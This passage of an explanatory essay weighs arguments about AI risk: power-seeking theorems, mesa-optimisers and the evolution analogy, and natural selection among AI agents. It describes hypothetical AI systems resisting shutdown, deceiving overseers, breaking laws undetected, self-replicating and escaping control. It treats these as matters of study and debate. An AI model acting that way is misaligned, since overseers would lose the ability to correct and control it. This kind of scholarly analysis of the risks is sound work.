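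Their theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. They consider every way of reassigning any reward function's numbers to the states, as with the 24 orders above. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle somewhere else instead, the reassignments that make shutdown the best place to end up never outnumber those that make it best to end up elsewhere. When there are many alternatives, the imbalance can be very large. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to prefer either direction, even though one leaves it more options.

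The theorem covers optimal behaviour for a given reward function, which trained systems rarely achieve. It also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved this, and they only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. The theorem's most important limit may be that it counts every reassignment equally, whereas developers try to choose a good one. In the small example, six of the 24 orders favour shutdown, and the other 18 would not matter to a developer who could reliably pick one of those six.

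### Whether AI systems will act on final goals

As Drexler points out, the thesis applies only to systems that act on final goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a system that tidies a house without acting on a final goal. It follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would reliably produce a tidy house, but it would not look for new ways to do so and would have no reason to guard its off switch. Grace adds that if systems that pursue goals relentlessly are as dangerous as Omohundro and Bostrom think, customers have a reason to buy less relentless ones.

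Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, expects people to build more goal-directed systems because these can take over human work. People can already give a language model an objective and let it make a plan, carry it out and revise it. Even if such a system is not a perfect maximiser, it could work out that an interruption would end its task. Whether it would then resist depends on what else it has learned to care about, which we cannot predict just from the fact that it has goals.

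### Whether power is worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that Bostrom is too quick to conclude that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time. Similarly, an AI system that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the way. Some people reply that a superintelligent AI could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of what the AI wants. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about agents with several goals. Power might help with many of them, but the agent must also be willing to accept humanity's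 disempowerment to get it.

Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. In a one-off decision between two options with different expected consequences, each option is equally likely to be the better one, even if one is survival and the other is shutdown. With more options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose one with predictable consequences. In decisions that unfold in stages, Gallow finds that the agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires and towards options that leave it more choices later.

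The bias towards later choices explains why 75 per cent of goals favour staying on in the example above. But plans that seek power also tend to have less predictable consequences, which counts against them. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow admitted to having no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe, and that understanding the danger will take careful empirical work.

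Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue it. This seems right about the agent after the change, but before the change the chess robot still judges its options by how much chess will result, and switching its goal to checkers is a bad option by that measure.

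Tarsney uses a similar method to Gallow's, with randomly generated goals, but judges the thesis more favourably. Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but also proves that no measure of power that is useful in this way can rank every pair of options. Money and a good reputation, for instance, are both forms of power, and which of them gives an agent more power depends on its goal. In such cases the thesis makes no prediction. It becomes more informative when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve its goal at least as well as it could from any other position. The thesis is therefore more informative about the very powerful systems that worry Bostrom than about systems that choose among a few modest options.

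### People who pursue these goals for AI

An AI system with no final goal of its own may still gain protection and resources because people want it to have them. Estep (2026) argues in *Instrumental succession* that this is already happening. Estep thinks that today's leading language models have no fixed final goal and contain users' goals only "as a river contains water". But the companies that run them guard them against attack and unauthorised access, try to stop competitors from copying them, improve their abilities and raise huge sums for chips and energy. These efforts serve nearly the same instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed, and commercial competition is enough to explain them.

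Estep predicts that the pursuit of these goals will gradually pass from people to AI systems, and calls this instrumental succession. Estep compares it to a car with both a human driver and a self-driving system. The system learns from everything the driver does and takes over more and more of the driving, until the driver's controls no longer work. As evidence that people are handing over work, Estep cites Anthropic's figures showing that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Estep does not rule out a sudden, hostile takeover, but thinks an AI system in the later stages of this process might not need one.

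The figures are good evidence that people delegate work to AI, but weaker evidence that the systems acquire the motives behind that work. A model can write most of a company's security software without any tendency to defend itself. A company also has a reason to protect its business rather than any particular model, and may gladly replace an old model with a better one. Estep's argument is stronger where a system controls critical infrastructure, because its operators might refuse to switch it off even if the system would not resist.

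## The view that human evolution is a warning about the goals of trained AI

Instrumental convergence concerns what agents will do to achieve their goals, whatever those goals are, so it doesn't predict which goals trained AI systems will have. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to have goals that nobody intended, and their best-known argument for this is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped genes to spread, yet it produced people who want sweet food, sex and friendship, and who use contraception, which keeps their genes from spreading. AI training also optimises hard for one thing, so it too may produce agents that want other things.

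Much of the disagreement is about how likely AI training is to produce such agents, which "may" leaves open. Yudkowsky and Soares defend something close to the claim that it almost certainly will, at least with today's methods, while some of their critics accept only that it could.

### Why people want sugar rather than fitness

Yudkowsky explained the human side of the argument in two essays in 2007. One of them, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and a taste for them led people to the food they most needed. People still have that taste, although calories are now cheap enough to harm people in rich countries. Ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything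 our ancestors ate. Someone whose goal was to spread their genes would never eat a biscuit unless they were starving, but people enjoy biscuits because they still have the old adaptation.

People's use of contraception has a similar explanation. A post on Econlib (2010) quotes the writer Robert Wright, who argues that selection gave people a love of sex, and then a love of the babies who arrived nine months later, rather than an overwhelming conscious desire for children. This was enough to keep people reproducing until contraception separated sex from pregnancy.

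Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* asks why natural selection gave humans "a thousand shards of desire" instead of the single goal of spreading their genes. A creature with that goal would need no separate hunger or curiosity, because it would eat and explore whenever it saw that doing so would lead to more descendants. But people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, and animals were learning from rewards long before any of them could plan. A child who eats fatty food in autumn is more likely to survive the winter. A brain without foresight cannot work this out, so selection built brains that find fat rewarding. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed, which took a much smaller change to the brain than rebuilding all its motives around one goal.

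Yudkowsky was glad of this result, since creatures that cared only about reproduction would not value music or play. With AI, however, people would be in the role that natural selection played in human evolution, and the AI's new desires might exclude what people value.

The explanation does not automatically apply to AI, because it depends on natural selection being unable to redesign a whole mind at once. Yudkowsky contrasts selection with a human engineer, who would have written the goal down explicitly. AI developers fall between the two, since they cannot write in a goal by hand but can change the reward and start training again.

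### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) develops a general framework for this kind of divergence. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimiser because it does no searching, even though somebody searched for a design that would keep water in the bottle.

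Training is an optimiser because it searches for good parameters. If it finds a network that also searches, there are two optimisers, each with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call training the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they translate as "below". In their evolutionary example, natural selection is the base optimiser and the human brain is a mesa-optimiser. Most organisms, such as plants, only follow rules that selection has tuned, so they are not optimisers.

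The paper summarises the relationship in two formulas:

θ* = argmax<sub>θ</sub> E[O<sub>base</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>)], where π<sub>θ</sub> = argmax<sub>π</sub> E[O<sub>mesa</sub>(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π for its behaviour and E for an average over situations. The network selects the behaviour that best serves its own objective, O<sub>mesa</sub>. Training selects the parameters whose behaviour scores best on the training objective, O<sub>base</sub>. The network's objective affects its score only through its behaviour, so we cannot tell from the score which objective the network has, as with the truthful assistant and its checker.

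Suppose developers train an agent to find doors in mazes, and every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. If the developers put both into a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first will go to the doors and the second to the furniture, and both will navigate equally well. Hubinger and colleagues call the second agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective matched the training objective only in the training mazes. Similarly, a cleaning robot whose goal is to collect dust would vacuum the floor while that is the easiest source, then move on to the soil in the flowerpots.

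Inner alignment is the problem of getting an AI's own goals to match its training objective. It is separate from outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what developers want. An AI could go wrong in either way, but the argument from evolution is usually about inner alignment.

Hubinger and colleagues also give two reasons to expect proxies. First, a proxy takes less thinking to pursue. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain just avoids it. Second, early humans could not perceive DNA, so wanting to spread their genes would have required an inborn idea of what genes are.

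Training will not always produce a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when it would. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs different behaviour. It can tune the system's responses to each kind separately, or it can spend f(x) bits on making the system able to do x bits of searching for itself. The total for each situation is

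(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 5, so tuning supplies 97.5 bits and the system's own search supplies 5. With 40 kinds, the best choice is x = 20, so tuning supplies 15 bits and the search supplies 20. More varied tasks therefore favour systems that search for themselves. This matters because developers now train AI agents on very varied tasks. However, the model is too simple to predict when a real system would become an optimiser.

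Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution cautiously, as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Their argument about red doors doesn't depend on the analogy. One of their reasons for expecting proxy goals applies less well to language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value. But knowing what people value is different from wanting it. Our ancestors knew what grandchildren were and still wanted many things that did nothing to produce more of them.

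### The accident of kindness

Yudkowsky and Soares made evolution central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they use it to argue against the intuitive idea that selecting AIs for friendly responses will produce friendly AIs. They also argue that the result of training would be hard to predict. Aliens who knew what our ancestors ate might expect modern people to crave bear fat with honey and salt, rather than ice cream. Similarly, someone who knew exactly how an AI was trained might still be unable to predict its goals.

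*Human Values Are Contingent*, one of the book's online supplements, applies this reasoning to kindness. People often wince when they see somebody drop a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this reaction began with the need to tell friends from enemies. In their account, early humans had to predict one another, which was hard, but each could use their own brain as a template for other people's. They evolved an ability to imagine being someone else, and they began to feel some of what they imagined. Friendship, romantic love and love of family later merged into a more general goodwill.

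An AI system does not start with a humanlike brain, and it has no toes or pain signals, so it must learn to model people as something unlike itself. It can predict their feelings without sharing them.

Evolution does not always produce kindness. Lions, for example, routinely kill the cubs of rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, and so help relatives in exact proportion to shared ancestry and feel nothing for anyone else. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they doubt that rerunning evolution from jellyfish onward would produce human values again, so they don't expect developers to recreate human kindness by training AI in simulated tribes. They also think the genome's small size favoured real friendliness and honesty over elaborate pretence.

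Accidents of culture also shaped human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing, played an important part in ending slavery in most of the world. They don't think raising an AI like a child could give it such values, because the same upbringing would affect a different kind of mind differently.

This is close to Zador and LeCun's argument, but about a different trait. They infer that AI will lack the urge to dominate because that urge came from our evolutionary history. If the inference is sound, it also gives a reason to doubt that AI will be kind by default. Someone who accepts it for dominance but rejects it for kindness needs to point to something in AI training that favours kindness, such as the human writing models learn from or the rewards developers choose.

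Yudkowsky and Soares compare human kindness to the blood in a human arm. A robot arm works without blood, so an AI may achieve what kindness achieved for our ancestors without being kind. But engineers wanted robot arms to grip things and found a way to do it without blood. They might also find another way to make an AI kind. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is possible in principle and might be achievable with decades of work and unlimited retries. Their pessimism about the near future therefore depends on how well training can instil a chosen goal, and we cannot learn that from the history of primates.

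### Two training runs or one

The evolutionary argument usually treats our ancestors' surroundings as the training environment and the modern world as a new setting, like the maze with blue doors. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) rejects this comparison. (A sharp left turn is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many domains while the methods that kept its goals in line stop working.) Brains learn throughout life from rewards and prediction errors, and a person born today does that learning in the modern world, not the ancestral one. So Pope regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, in which fresh copies of a similar system learned from different data. Differences in their behavior are therefore unsurprising. A child who eats ice cream finds it rewarding and so learns to want more.

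Pope thinks human "misalignment" with fitness has a cause specific to evolution, which adjusted a learning process from outside and left it to run on rewards that didn't include fitness. Pope compares evolution to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but other manufacturers can learn nothing from this because they don't use landmines. Most of Pope's essay uses the same difference between evolution and AI training to argue against a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

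The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this is not very reassuring. If an agent's values depend on the details of its own learning, developers who keep changing data and methods may keep getting different values.

Pope's objection also overlooks the reward system that children inherit. Children today learn afresh what to eat, but selection tuned that system when sugar was scarce, and it still rewards sugar where sugar is plentiful. AI developers can create a similar problem if they build an automatic scorer from people's judgements of weak systems and then use it to train strong ones. So the human case remains a fair warning about rewards that stay the same after the conditions they suited have changed. It is weaker evidence that an AI would end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded.

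### What genes can specify

Alexander Turner, whose theorem about power-seeking appeared in the previous section, has a related objection. People form the idea of death during their lives, and each brain stores it in different connections. The genome is fixed before birth, so it cannot contain an instruction to find that idea and attach fear to it. Researchers face a similar problem when they try to find where a trained network represents trees. Genes can more easily specify simple things, such as a reward for sweetness, an aversion to pain, and the rules by which the brain learns. Turner infers that people learn most of their values.

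If so, selection had no direct way to make people value fitness, however strongly it favoured those who reproduced. We could then infer little from that failure about gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters that hold an AI's learned ideas. Turner and Pope both think it is more useful to compare AI training with learning during a human lifetime.

| | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime of learning |
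|---|---|---|
| **What corresponds to gradient descent** | Natural selection | Learning in the brain |
| **What corresponds to the training objective** | Inclusive genetic fitness | Reward signals and errors in prediction |
| **What corresponds to the trained system** | The human brain as a product of evolution | One adult |
| **What corresponds to a new setting** | The modern world | Emigration, sudden wealth or a new drug |
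| **What people end up wanting** | Many things that once helped genes to spread | Mostly things connected with past rewards, but seldom reward itself |

Genes may have more influence than Turner's argument suggests. They can direct a baby's attention towards faces and make contact with a parent comforting, so that most children learn to love the people who look after them. Selection can favour inborn rewards that tend to produce useful values, even if it cannot specify the values themselves.

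Comparing AI training to learning within a human lifetime also leaves some of the original worry in place. Many people would refuse a drug that gave them constant pleasure, because they have come to care about their families or their work rather than the rewards that helped them learn to care. An AI could likewise come to care about something other than its reward, which could be good or bad depending on what that was.

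### Whether fitness was ever the target

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala challenges the premise that selection optimised people for fitness. He argues that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them. *Concepts of fitness and selection*, a paper on evolutionary theory, also argues that fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

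In Sotala's example, a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths: 36 pale ones with two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 intermediate ones with one light and one dark copy, and 16 dark ones with two dark copies. The breeder lets all the pale moths breed, but only 36 of the intermediate ones and 8 of the dark ones. If each passes on 100 gene copies, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45 new copies per original copy. The dark variant goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The light variant's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. These figures measure how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths, but it would be odd to say the breeder was trying to increase fitness.

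In nature, the favoured trait often changes. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths became more common, and cleaner air later reversed the trend. Some bacteria gain an advantage by producing a poison together with its antidote. Once only immune bacteria remain, those that stop making the poison save energy and take over. The antidote is then useless, and after the bacteria lose it, making the poison becomes an advantage again.

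Sotala concludes that selection gave people many desires, including for sex, for children and for things that compete with having children, and that people still have these desires. They were never selected for one thing and then switched to another. Limiting families is also an old practice. Among the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children, and in a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. The desire for children also persists. In a 2022 poll, only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any. Sotala thinks an AI trained towards one constant goal might stay even closer to it than people have stayed to the things selection favoured.

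A commenter on Sotala's article calls the comparison with a moth breeder misleading. A breeder chooses a colour, which determines each variant's fitness, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which moths survive, and therefore which colour spreads. The commenter argues that survival and reproduction explain both the darkening and the later lightening, so it is reasonable to say that selection optimised for them. The commenter adds that AI training can shift in the same way. A program learning the board game Go may be rewarded for a simple trick until its opponents learn to defend against it, even though the objective is always to win.

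Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) agrees that natural selection cannot want anything, but does not find this reassuring, because a capable AI might likewise notice that people's wishes for it were never entirely coherent, and it need not care about those wishes anyway. Soares also denies that loving one's children is nearly the same as wanting to spread one's genes. He argues that the two desires lead to the same behaviour only while children carry their parents' genes, and that most parents would go on loving a child who somehow swapped their DNA for silicon.

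Sotala's account may describe evolution better, but it is less reassuring about AI than it seems. Even if training gives an AI exactly the desires that training favours, the maze with red doors favours a desire for red things as much as a desire for doors. Developers would still have to make sure that the training data ruled out every goal except the one they wanted.

### Humanity's success

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that people who cite evolution as an alignment failure have misread the result. Cannell takes evolution's standard to be roughly the number of copies of our genes, and by that standard humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. People do not need to think about fitness for this to count as success, though some have thought about something very like it, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines. Cannell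 adds that if high intelligence usually stopped species from reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that had died out.

Several commenters reply that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not genes that increase its size. One commenter, TekhneMakre, shows that the two can conflict. A gene might give its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species, while every copy of it slightly reduces everyone's offspring. In the equation for the spread of a type, the loss to everyone multiplies W<sub>A</sub> and W<sub>B</sub> by the same number, so it cancels out. The gene spreads even if the species shrinks or dies out. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

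Cannell answers that the choice of measure doesn't matter, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure, whereas the feared outcome with AI is a complete failure that ends in human extinction. TekhneMakre objects that if we pick an impressive outcome and then say it was the aim all along, no search could ever count as missing its aim.

TekhneMakre seems right about what selection favours. But Cannell shows that agents can want other things and still serve the process that made them, for a long time and on a large scale, as long as their desires keep having the same effects as before. One commenter puts world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, just above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, and expects groups that have more children to replace those that have fewer. Selection would then correct the divergence over many generations. AI developers can make corrections much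 faster, unless the system can prevent them and has a reason to.

The absence of ruins from extinct technological civilisations is weak evidence that species usually survive after developing effective contraception. We know of only one species that has built a technological civilisation, our own, and it has had effective modern contraception for only a few generations. That is too short a time to tell from our own case whether such species usually die out soon afterwards.

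### What one case can support

Human evolution shows that a powerful optimising process can produce capable agents that do not share its objective, so even strong optimisation does not guarantee the intended goal. Sotala accepts this. In reply to comments, Sotala rejects the claim that an AI would change beyond recognition, but not the claim that it might stop pursuing its intended goal when circumstances change.

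The likelihood of divergence is harder to judge from one example. Suppose that human evolution and AI training were two random draws from the same pool of optimising processes, and that we initially considered every rate of divergence in that pool, from 0 to 100 per cent, equally plausible. After seeing one process diverge, we should give the next a two-thirds chance of diverging, but only a 19 per cent chance that the rate is above 90 per cent and a 2 per cent chance that it is above 99 per cent. So even on these assumptions, the human case could make divergence likely but not nearly certain. Pope would reject the assumptions, since the objection is that the two processes do not belong in the same pool. Other animals add little evidence, because natural selection produced them too.

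A claim of near certainty needs support from facts about AI training. Hubinger and colleagues argue, for example, that if many objectives fit the training data equally well, most of them will be unintended. This argument is a reason for concern, but it has the same weakness as counting the goals that favour staying on. Developers can also add data to rule out some of the unintended objectives.

Even if an AI's goals are likely to diverge from the intended ones, the result need not be disastrous. Soares treats it as a separate, more controversial claim that the future would go badly if AI valued goodness only the way people value fitness. The argument for this claim is that small differences between goals grow as an agent gains more options. Contraception fits this pattern, since wanting sex and wanting descendants led to much the same behaviour until people could easily have one without the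 other. But the size of the human population shows that the result can still be good, by at least one measure, when goals differ greatly.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about the evolutionary argument, a character called Simplicia objects that developers train AI systems for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. This is relevant evidence, and there is far more of it than there is about the evolution of intelligent species. But it is mostly evidence about behaviour rather than goals. The agent that sought red things also behaved as its developers had trained it to until the doors changed colour. Developers can test an AI by changing the doors on purpose and seeing where it goes, but nobody could run such tests on our ancestors.

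## The view that AI systems are themselves coming under natural selection

Even if developers could give an AI system exactly the goals they intended, they could not decide which AI systems other people use and copy. Some systems spread widely, others soon disappear, and developers borrow from the ones that succeed. Hendrycks regards this as the beginning of natural selection and expects it to favour systems that serve themselves at people's expense. If he is right, the fact that AI did not evolve in the past is no reason to expect that it will not become selfish.

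### From competition to selfishness

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, pursuing their own ends with little regard for people, even if nobody designs them that way.

The first premise applies Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems vary, because companies use different models and give them different goals and limits. They differ in how widely people copy them, because some do more useful work at a lower price. They also pass on their traits, because companies with weaker designs imitate stronger designs. Competition between companies, and between countries, creates the selection pressure, because an organisation that turns down a more effective agent loses ground to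 one that uses it.

Hendrycks illustrates the second premise with a story in which one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a less scrupulous company tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and they can also break the law on the rare occasions when it helps. They therefore do better, and other companies adopt them. Hendrycks expects agents that deceive people and gain power to spread for the same reason.

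Supervision weakens in the meantime. Managers check an agent's work carefully at first, but stop after months without an error. Later they give it whole projects, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Agents last longer if they talk their overseers out of switching them off or become essential to a power grid. Once AI systems develop their own successors, the original designers' intentions soon stop mattering.

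Hendrycks does not think one careful developer could prevent this, because others would outcompete it by building less considerate agents. Hendrycks also does not expect AI to evolve kindness towards people. In Boudry and Friederich's summary of this argument, animals evolve to help others mainly when those others are relatives or can return the favour, and neither condition is likely to hold between people and AI systems that surpass them in every way.

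The story about the law assumes that breaking it has few drawbacks for the agent. Suppose that agents willing to break the law win 5 per cent more contracts, but that the authorities catch and shut down one in ten of them. For every 100 copies that law-abiding agents leave, the lawbreakers leave 105 × 0.9 = 94.5, so the lawbreakers gradually disappear. If the authorities catch only one in fifty, the lawbreakers leave 102.9 and spread. Competition therefore favours selfish agents only where people detect or punish selfishness poorly. Hendrycks's proposed remedies, which include constraints on what agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation, can be understood as ways of changing these numbers.

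### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related warning, *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection comes from an open environment and nobody controls which systems multiply.

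Both kinds of selection already exist on a small scale. Programmers have used genetic algorithms to breed solutions since the 1960s, generating many candidates, keeping the best and varying them again. Tierra, by contrast, is a sealed digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Such worlds have produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and arms races between them, although nobody set these as goals.

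The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent research system, takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests whether the new version does anything useful. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents leave descendants. Boudry is right that this is still breeding, but changing the test, for example to measure how much computing time an agent can obtain for itself, would be enough to bring the system much closer to an ecosystem.

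Müller and colleagues doubt that breeding AI systems is safe. Farmers selected cattle for traits such as the taste of their milk, which did not affect how well farmers could control the herd. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the team expects this selection to make AI systems better able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

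Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control over reproduction selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a clean-up operation deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies of a self-replicating program but only 90 per cent of a rare variant that hides better, and the survivors then multiply back to the original number. If one copy in a thousand is initially the variant, it makes up about 1 per cent of the population after one round, 9 per cent after two and half after three. The variant does not need to be clever. Even rabies, a simple virus, manipulates the mammals it infects. They therefore think that evolvable AI could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence, and they want people to keep complete, centralised control over its reproduction.

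### Natural selection as a matter of degree

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks infers too much from this. Many processes meet these minimal conditions but bear little resemblance to the evolution of wild animals. Boudry and Friederich borrow the idea of Darwinian spaces from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Some populations are clear cases of natural selection, while others are marginal, such as empires, which grow at different rates but have no clearly defined offspring.

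AI development is far from a clear case of natural selection, because engineers make large changes with some foresight, companies borrow from their rivals, and people decide which systems to keep. Large redesigns can interrupt the kind of gradual improvement that gave animals their defences. Borrowing also weakens the link between a useful trait and the system that first had it. If an aggressive AI agent succeeds because of a clever planning method, a rival company can copy the method without the aggression.

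But sharing does not remove selection altogether. Bacteria often exchange genes, which helps antibiotic resistance spread faster. A trait that helps AI systems win customers or avoid deletion could spread between companies in the same way, whether or not it benefited people. Boudry and Friederich's point about who does the selecting is therefore their most important.

They compare AI to domesticated animals. Breeders can select for docility, obedience and a lack of aggression, and experimenters have produced tame foxes by letting only the friendliest breed. The gene variants that make poodles fluffy are "selfish" in the technical sense that they cause their own spread, but this does not make poodles selfish. A trait of an AI system could likewise spread because people liked it, without the system having any concern for itself.

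Hendrycks would answer that competition forces companies to accept traits they dislike. Boudry and Friederich reply that a ruthless market is still not blind selection, and look for parallels in other risky technologies such as aviation and nuclear energy. The comparison with aviation holds only partly, because plane crashes are public and passengers can switch airlines, while customers may see no sign that an AI agent is misleading them to win more business.

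Boudry and Friederich do accept a conditional version of the argument. If highly intelligent AI systems "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, selection could make them dominant and power-hungry, and they would resist anyone who tried to reprogram them or switch them off.

### Whether domestication would last

One of Boudry's replies to the warning about selecting for ability is that developers have bred chess programs for greater ability for decades, and programs that easily beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than the early ones. This is good evidence that ability does not automatically bring a wish to escape. But skill at chess doesn't help a program resist the people who run it. Developers now select AI agents for writing software and finding security flaws, because customers pay for these things. Both skills would help an agent that had some reason to get out,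 so selecting for them can make escapes more likely even if it doesn't make agents want to escape.

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls the whole process. Once developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter it, so hobbyists, competitors and criminals all select too. A company may breed for docility while a platform that uses its model favours whatever holds people's attention. Boudry answers that domestication has nearly always had many breeders. Countless people bred dogs without a common plan and produced very different dogs. When many selectors want different things, AI systems should be less likely to converge on a single dangerous type.

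Whether independent selectors push AI systems in the same direction depends on how much the selectors want the same things. Dog breeders wanted different sizes and coats, but nearly all of them wanted dogs that tolerated people, and nearly all dogs do. AI companies serve different markets, but most want customers to keep coming back. If flattering users or making them dependent achieves this, many companies could independently push their systems to do so.

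In July 2026 PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticisms and a reply to them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that when the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, people should prepare for the worst outcome in that range. Boudry responds that this precautionary principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. Boudry concedes that even critics of the principle make an exception for irreversible catastrophes, but doubts that knowing how to build AI qualifies someone to judge whether it will have goals like an animal's.

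The reply adds that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour and so might miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this, but points out that dog breeders knew nothing about genetics either. Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that evolution did not cause the copying, but say that the copying makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

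They had earlier asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that natural selection had shaped in the wild over a very long time, whereas people have bred AI systems from the start. The objection has some force against the idea that AI will soon evolve dangerous abilities in the wild, but less if developers build those abilities in first. A coronavirus had to evolve its ability to infect cells, but an AI system can learn to break into computers during training.

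Both sides want a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though Boudry thinks someone will eventually release one anyway, by accident or on purpose. He expects a long arms race rather than a disaster, since antivirus software has kept computer viruses in check for decades and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails, so feral AI might keep much of its ancestors' docility. But the success of antivirus software is weak evidence about programs that adapt. Most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, which is why Boudry and Friederich themselves list them as a marginal case of evolution.

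Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell when breeding is turning into something else. They would check a system for five properties:

1. It can create new copies or instances of itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
3. It has some means of varying them.
4. Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, user engagement or sales.
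5. It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

Developers of high-impact agents would record which earlier systems each agent descends from, and regulators would forbid some steps, such as an agent acquiring computing power on its own. This approach is more useful than arguing over whether AI is really Darwinian, because a system that has four of the properties today can gain the fifth through a software update.

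### Who selects AI systems today

For now, people decide which AI systems multiply. Developers choose which models to train further and release, business customers choose which to build into their products, and users choose which to keep using. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild. It argues that these choices mostly favour friendly, cooperative systems, because a company whose chatbot encouraged suicide would quickly change it.

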